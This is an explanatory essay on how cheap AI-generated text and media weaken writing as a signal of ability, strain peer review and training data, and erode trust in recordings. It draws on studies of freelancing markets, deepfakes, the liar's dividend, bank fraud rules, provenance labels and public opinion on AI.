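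Filters of this kind are best at catching the same message sent to a million people. AI makes it cheap to write a different, plausible message to each person, such as a request for advice that mentions a professor's latest article. The professor may spend a minute on each one deciding whether a real student wrote it. (A fraudulent message can do far more damage.) If she stops answering strangers, she saves time, but real students lose a way to reach her.

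### When good writing stops predicting good work

Readers have often used writing to judge other things, such as the writer's ability. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal can distinguish able people from others if able people can produce it more easily. A programmer who understands a job might write a specific, relevant cover letter in 20 minutes, while one who doesn't might need two hours. If AI lets both write it in one minute, the employer can no longer learn much from the letter.

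Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert tested this in 2025 with applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for a worker with a well-tailored application before AI writing tools arrived, but not afterwards.

Galdin and Silbert then used a model fitted to the earlier data to estimate what would happen if written applications carried no information. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These estimates come from a simulated market, so they are less certain than the change in what employers would pay.

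A second study, by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, examined what happened when a large freelancing site launched an AI cover-letter tool. People who gained access wrote letters that matched the job better, and employers replied to them more often. But across the site, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51 per cent. Employers gave more weight to applicants' past work. That is sensible for each employer, but someone looking for a first job has no past work to show.

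Something similar has happened with scientific papers. In a December 2025 study in *Science*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues examined 2.1 million papers on three sites where researchers post early versions of their work. They used changes in word choice to identify authors who had started using AI. Those authors then posted more papers than similar authors who had not, about a third more on one site and over half more on the other two.

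More complex writing went with a higher chance of later journal publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The researchers had to infer AI use from the text, so they will have misclassified some papers, and the data end in mid-2024. But the reversal is hard to explain if polished prose was still a reliable sign of good research.

Some of this change is good. The largest increases in output were among researchers who probably spoke English as a second language. Reviewers who used polished English to judge papers were partly grading people's English, and some good research must have been underrated as a result. They now need a better way to decide what deserves their attention.

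### Making authors prove they understand

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying to create a new signal. Its *Explaining the New Policies* describes a problem much like curl's. AI makes it easier for people to write papers that solve important problems, even when they don't understand those problems or why they matter. A paper written without that understanding can be correct and still lead to a useless talk.

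For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits each author to five submissions, names the authors and publishes every paper. Everyone may use AI but must say how. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The video is a signal in Spence's sense because someone who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't may have to study for weeks first.

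Despite the rules, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous meetings and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. If each paper needs three reviews, each of the 99 committee members is responsible for about 50, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers, although members can pass some to outside reviewers. A limit of five papers can't do much when the growth comes from more authors, or from authors who used to submit one paper and now submit three.

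Submissions might have grown even faster without the rules. Two related conferences with earlier deadlines grew by 50 and 66 per cent, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference, grew from 20,000 submissions to 60,000. None of these is a close comparison, because AI's mathematical ability was improving from month to month. The list also predates the deadline for videos, and STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. The number withdrawn would be a good measure of whether the video deters people who can't explain their papers.

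Other researchers still have to decide whether to read a paper after STOC rejects it, because STOC required authors to post each paper on a public preprint site before submitting it. The authors can also send it to another conference. Naming the authors can bias reviewers. In an experiment at a 2017 conference, reviewers who could see authors' names favoured papers by famous researchers and from top universities more than reviewers who could not. This bias could hurt an unknown researcher with a correct proof, though a good video might help.

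STOC also lets reviewers use AI to check proofs and search earlier work. If checking ordinary papers becomes as easy as checking formal proofs already is, much of the reviewers' burden could go away. Choosing which of 1,665 correct results to discuss during a week in Atlanta is harder to automate.

### Why AI developers can filter what they read

AI developers collect more web pages than any human could read, so cheap text could harm them as well. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described an extreme case they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Unusual phrases and facts vanished first. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10 per cent of the original text in every round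 greatly reduced the damage.

In the harshest version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced everything before it. On the real web, old pages mostly remain. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed later in 2024 how much this matters. In a simple statistical model, if the first generation has an error of E and each new dataset replaces the last, the error after n generations is nE. If each new dataset joins the old ones, the error is at most:

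E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is 10E in the first case and no more than 1.55E in the second, where it can never exceed about 1.64E. In the second case, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so its mistakes have less effect. Experiments with small language models gave similar results.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had a less reassuring result from a mathematical model, in which even 1 per cent of poor synthetic data could stop an AI model from improving as its training set grew. In other work, the effect depended on the kind of AI text. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 language models and found that a mixture of one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text could bring models to the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone. Training only on AI-written textbooks worked worse. Developers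 now produce synthetic data on purpose, so the 2024 experiment is best read as a warning about carelessly copying AI text into training data.

Developers also have a strong private reason to be careful about training data. Suppose a company spends $500 million on a model, and training on unfiltered web pages would make it 2 per cent less valuable. The company would gain by spending up to $10 million on a filter. It keeps the whole benefit, so it doesn't need anyone else to contribute, and it can test the filter by training small models with and without it.

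Readers also lose time, but each loses too little for a filter to be worth paying for. The developer's filter doesn't help readers, because it removes bad pages from the company's own copy but not from the web. A large developer also has older copies and private records, so it can do without many newer pages and has less reason to care about the quality of the public web. But a university researcher who starts collecting pages today has to pay to clean them.

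## Public trust and the spread of convincing fakes

AI has made recordings almost as easy to fake as text. When someone films a crime, whether other people believe the film depends partly on how many convincing fakes they think exist. Each new fake therefore makes honest recordings a little less persuasive. The person who made the fake loses nothing when viewers doubt those recordings, because they belong to other people. News reports and phone calls from strangers also depend on shared trust, and nobody can stop liars from exploiting that trust or charge them for doing so.

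### How fakes weaken genuine evidence

Suppose someone accuses a mayor of taking a bribe, and a viewer thinks the accusation is as likely to be true as false. Then a clip appears that seems to show the bribe. If the accusation is true, there is a 0.8 chance that such a clip would appear. If it is false, someone might fake one, with probability f. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives:

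chance that the accusation is true = 0.8/(0.8 + f)

| Chance of a clip if the accusation is false (f) | Viewer's belief after seeing the clip |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 50% |

The clip is the same in every row. When f is 0.4, the viewer would need seven clips from independent sources to be as sure as one clip made them when f was 0.01. Honest witnesses and reporters have to find that extra evidence.

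Each fake slightly lowers trust in every genuine clip. Suppose there are 1,000 true accusations and 1,000 false ones, which produce 800 genuine clips and, with f at 0.01, ten fakes. An eleventh fake lowers a viewer's belief in each genuine clip by about 0.12 percentage points. Over 800 clips, that adds up to roughly the same loss as viewers no longer believing one of them at all. Once there are 400 fakes, another one does less than half as much damage, because viewers already doubt what they see.

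This calculation assumes that viewers know f. Someone who still thinks f is 0.01 when it has risen to 0.4 will be 99 per cent sure of accusations that are true only two-thirds of the time, and so will believe too many fakes. Someone who thinks f is 0.4 when it is really 0.01 will be only 67 per cent sure of accusations that are nearly always true, and so will doubt too much genuine evidence. A public warning about fakes helps the first person but can lead others to make the second mistake. This risk is real because people meet misinformation less often than is commonly assumed but worry about it a good deal, according to research cited in *Echoes of Doubt*.

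### A model of truth and lies

*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models how many lies a news market produces. Producers earn money from visits and choose how much true and false information to publish. A share of consumers, ω, can spot every lie at no cost, and the rest can't spot any. A lie costs θ times as much to produce as a true report, where θ is less than 1.

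Lies are cheaper but attract only uninformed consumers. As lies become more common, true reports become scarcer and informed consumers spend more time on each one, so the mix settles. In the simplest version of the model, lies make up this share of new information:

P = 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

σ (sigma) measures how much more time people spend on news when there is more of it. If ω and θ add up to 1 or more, nobody publishes lies. With 60 per cent of consumers informed, for example, lies disappear once they cost at least 40 per cent as much as the truth. The table shows what happens as they become cheaper.

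| Cost of a lie relative to the truth (θ) | Share of lies: 60% informed, σ = 0.5 | Share of lies: 60% informed, σ = 0.1 | Share of lies: 80% informed, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 59% | 39% | 0% |
| 20% | 86% | 66% | 0% |
| 10% | 97% | 86% | 80% |

Cheaper lies never reduce the share of lies in this model. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet have good reason to think that AI makes lies cheaper relative to the truth, since a true story may still require interviews. The size of the effect depends on three numbers that nobody has measured for a real news market. Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”*, points out that without even rough estimates of these numbers, readers can't tell how large the effects might be.

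AI could also change how many people are informed, because producers can use it to hide lies better and consumers can use it to find them. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this contest the "drone war effect". They presume that the liars are winning, partly because people don't use AI to check everything they read, but this is their judgement and not a result of their model. Li would have the model let people choose how much to check, since AI could make checking easier too.

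The quality of information can fall even if nobody lies. When AI helps people find and use existing information, they know more right away. But news also reaches everyone sooner, so being first to learn something is worth less and producers may publish less. If they do, the total stock of information shrinks as old information goes out of date.

With the numbers Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for their graphs, a 40 per cent improvement in efficiency eventually shrinks the stock by about 16 per cent. Each person can still draw on about 18 per cent more information than before, because the gain in efficiency outweighs the smaller stock. In this example, people end up worse off only if AI services also take enough visits from producers to raise the services' share of reading time from 20 per cent to more than 43 per cent. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also sketch a case in which better processing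 alone leaves people worse informed, under different assumptions about how the value and cost of news respond. The model therefore shows only that quality can fall.

### Whether people can recognise AI media

People are poor at spotting AI images. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues showed readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung three pairs of pictures in early 2025 and asked whether AI had made the left picture, the right one, both or neither. Readers were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Only about 2 per cent got all three pairs right.

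An easier test that year gave somewhat better results. Microsoft showed about 12,500 people single images and asked whether each was real. They answered correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Image generators have improved since then, so both scores probably overstate how well people can do this now.

AI-made video now seems just as hard to recognise. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that Americans overwhelmingly failed to recognise AI-made videos, which changed their opinions as much as real ones did. This is worrying for anyone the videos misrepresent, but a fake that persuades only as well as a real campaign video may not change many votes.

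Recognising a deepfake (a realistic recording that AI has made or altered) doesn't fully protect the person it shows. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, viewers found a deepfake of a politician hard to believe, but it still gave them a false impression and lowered their opinion of the politician. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar result from two countries, where fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, although a real campaign could keep repeating the fake.

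### Dismissing real evidence as fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a guilty person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. In the bribe example, if f is 0.01, a guilty mayor gains little by calling a genuine clip fake. If f is 0.4, a reasonable viewer already thinks there is a one-in-three chance the mayor is innocent.

Five American experiments in 2021 and 2022 tested whether politicians gain support by falsely claiming that reports of a real scandal are fake. More than 15,000 people read or watched a report of a scandal involving one of four politicians. When people had read about the scandal, the false claim raised support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with no response. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to about 33 per cent.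 When people had watched a video, the claim clearly helped in only one of four tests.

That result was reassuring, but convincing AI video was rare at the time. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, repeated the test for video in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake.

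| Average rating out of 7 | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, first politician | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, second politician | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The false claim worked much better than the apology, but this contradicts the American results less directly than it seems to. An apology admits the offence, so it may have lowered the ratings, and Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw the video without a response to test this. They estimate that only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings came from greater doubt about the video. A larger experiment with today's video tools and a no-response group would show how much of the dividend remains after subtracting any harm done by apologising.

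Neither set of experiments found that a single false claim reduced general trust in the media. Grohmann and colleagues found that people who thought the video was fake trusted the media less, but these people could have distrusted the media already.

People also dismiss real recordings without a politician prompting them to. During the 2026 Iran war, AI videos were so common that some people thought a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was fake, according to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*. Courts can partly address this problem by questioning people under oath. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded remarks by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, might be deepfakes, and the judge ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made them. Because lying under oath is a crime, a witness has more reason to tell the truth than a politician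 posting online.

### Elections and trust in news

Studies of real elections have found much less harm than many feared. In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, counted only 27 AI-made items that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no clear evidence that they affected the results. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from elections around the world that year. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

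Both studies relied on cases that people had noticed, so they could have missed convincing fakes in private messages. They also cover an earlier generation of tools. But their findings fit what researchers know about political persuasion. Most voters already have firm opinions and see a great deal of other material.

Trust in news was falling long before AI could make convincing videos. In Gallup's surveys, about 70 per cent of Americans trusted the mass media in the 1970s, compared with 32 per cent in 2016 and 28 per cent in 2025. Across the dozens of countries that the Reuters Institute surveys, 40 per cent of people trusted most news in 2025, the same as in 2023. If AI had caused a collapse in trust, trust should have fallen more sharply in those two years. Other causes, such as political polarisation, could easily hide smaller effects.

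### Fraud has a price, and doubt usually doesn't

Someone who loses money to a fake voice or video knows how much they lost. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. A loss like this gives a company a strong reason to require a second check before large payments.

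Individual victims are less able to protect themselves, so it matters whether a bank shares their loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per case. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The receiving bank, which used to have little reason to look for criminals among its customers, now saves money by closing their accounts quickly. American banks generally owe nothing if the customer approved the payment, so they have less reason to stop it.

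Even the British rule doesn't charge the company whose software cloned the voice or the phone network that carried the call, and it covers only stolen money. British banks may hold suspicious payments for several days, which inconveniences honest customers. If people stop answering calls from unknown numbers, hospitals will have more trouble reaching patients' families, but that doesn't cost the banks anything.

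### Whether trusted newspapers gain

News outlets could profit from the spread of fakes if readers will pay for a source they can rely on. In an experiment on this question, Campante and colleagues randomly gave 17,199 people, 94 per cent of them subscribers, either the AI picture quiz or a similar one about which countries the pictures came from. The AI quiz made people more worried about misinformation. It also slightly lowered their trust in every outlet and platform they rated, including Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. An earlier version of the paper reported a fall of 0.1.

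People who took the AI quiz trusted the newspaper a little less but used it more. Their daily visits rose by 2.5 per cent in the first three days compared with the other group, and after five months the share still subscribing was 1.1 percentage points higher. Cancellations fell by about a third, which Campante and colleagues value at €456,000 a year for the newspaper. They argue that readers had even more reason to doubt the alternatives, so a good source became relatively more valuable.

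This experiment is the best evidence that a market can reward honesty when fakes spread, and it weakens the prediction that fakes will make news unprofitable. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model leaves out that reward because its producers have no reputation to protect. But the experiment mostly shows that existing subscribers stay. People's stated willingness to pay did not change, the extra visits faded within weeks, and a separate survey in February 2026 found no lasting change in attitudes.

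The reward also goes only to well-known outlets. A bystander with a phone has no reputation to make money from, and a reader who can't afford a subscription gets less of the benefit. A newspaper's extra income also doesn't raise the cost of publishing a fake.

### Labels that honest people have to add

A provenance label would let a bystander prove where a recording came from. The leading standard, C2PA, attaches to a file a signed record of the camera or program that produced it and any later edits. Some cameras and phones can add this record automatically, and several AI companies attach one to the images and videos their products make.

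The burden of labelling falls mostly on honest people, because forgers can leave the label off. In the bribe example with f at 0.4, suppose that forgers can't get a genuine camera label. If half of the people who film real events use labels, viewers can be sure of the labelled clips. But an unlabelled clip is then equally likely to come from a true or a false accusation, so belief in it falls from 67 to 50 per cent. If 90 per cent of honest people use labels, belief in an unlabelled clip falls to 17 per cent. A witness whose old phone can't add labels would then be less likely to be believed than if labels didn't exist.

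So far, few viewers see the labels. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, in a description they had to click to open. Platforms often strip the record from uploaded files. They gain little by keeping it, since a label helps viewers but may make a popular video less appealing. A California law is due to require large platforms to show this information from January 2027, which would solve that problem even if platforms don't benefit from labels. Labels still can't show whether people staged the scene in front of the camera.

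### A reputation that companies share

AI companies may have a reason to prevent fakes if the public blames the whole industry for them. The management researchers Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett call this shared standing a "reputation commons". When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at one company harms them all. Each company then gains from the others' good behaviour, even if it doesn't behave well itself.

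The chemical industry faced this problem after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. American chemical companies responded with a shared safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. King and Lenox found in 2000 that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that had not joined. At the time, the code had no outside inspections or serious penalties. Yet Barnett and King later found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one company did less damage to other companies' share prices. The industry had protected its reputation even though its members had not behaved much better.

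After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators did better with an inspection body they set up, which compares plants' results in front of the chief executives. The operators also knew the government could close all their plants after another accident. AI companies have a similar reason to want rules that bind their rivals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that some AI company leaders are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Inspectors can visit every reactor, but they could not check everyone able to make a fake with a downloaded model.

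A shared reputation also restrains an industry only if companies lose money when it suffers. AI companies don't seem to be losing customers over their reputation. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use has risen substantially since 2024 and that about a quarter of American adults now use one every day. It also finds that more people expect AI to harm society than to help it. A person can find a chatbot useful while disliking what AI does to everyone else, and giving up the chatbot wouldn't reduce the number of fakes.

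### Distrust in politics

Voters may be able to punish harms that customers don't. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that ask about AI in different ways. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five, although the wording affects the numbers a good deal because many people choose a neutral answer when offered one. In Pew's survey, 52 per cent of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent are more excited than concerned.

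Many people also want the government to act. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

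This view is harder to express by voting. In the same poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said neither party would do a good job. Although 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, a politician has little to lose on an issue where voters see no better alternative.

Data centres give opponents something more concrete to vote on. They featured in major races before the November midterm elections, Ortutay and Sanders report, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll in which most people opposed building more. A county that refuses a permit can cost an AI company a lot of money. But the loss is the same whether or not the company labels its images or stops people from cloning voices, so it gives the company no particular reason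 to do either. A law that made companies pay for ignoring such precautions would give them a reason to take them.

Political pressure also varies by country. A Gallup survey found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Fear for the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). American voters could therefore push for strict rules that other governments have little reason to copy, but a fake made abroad would reach American viewers just as easily.
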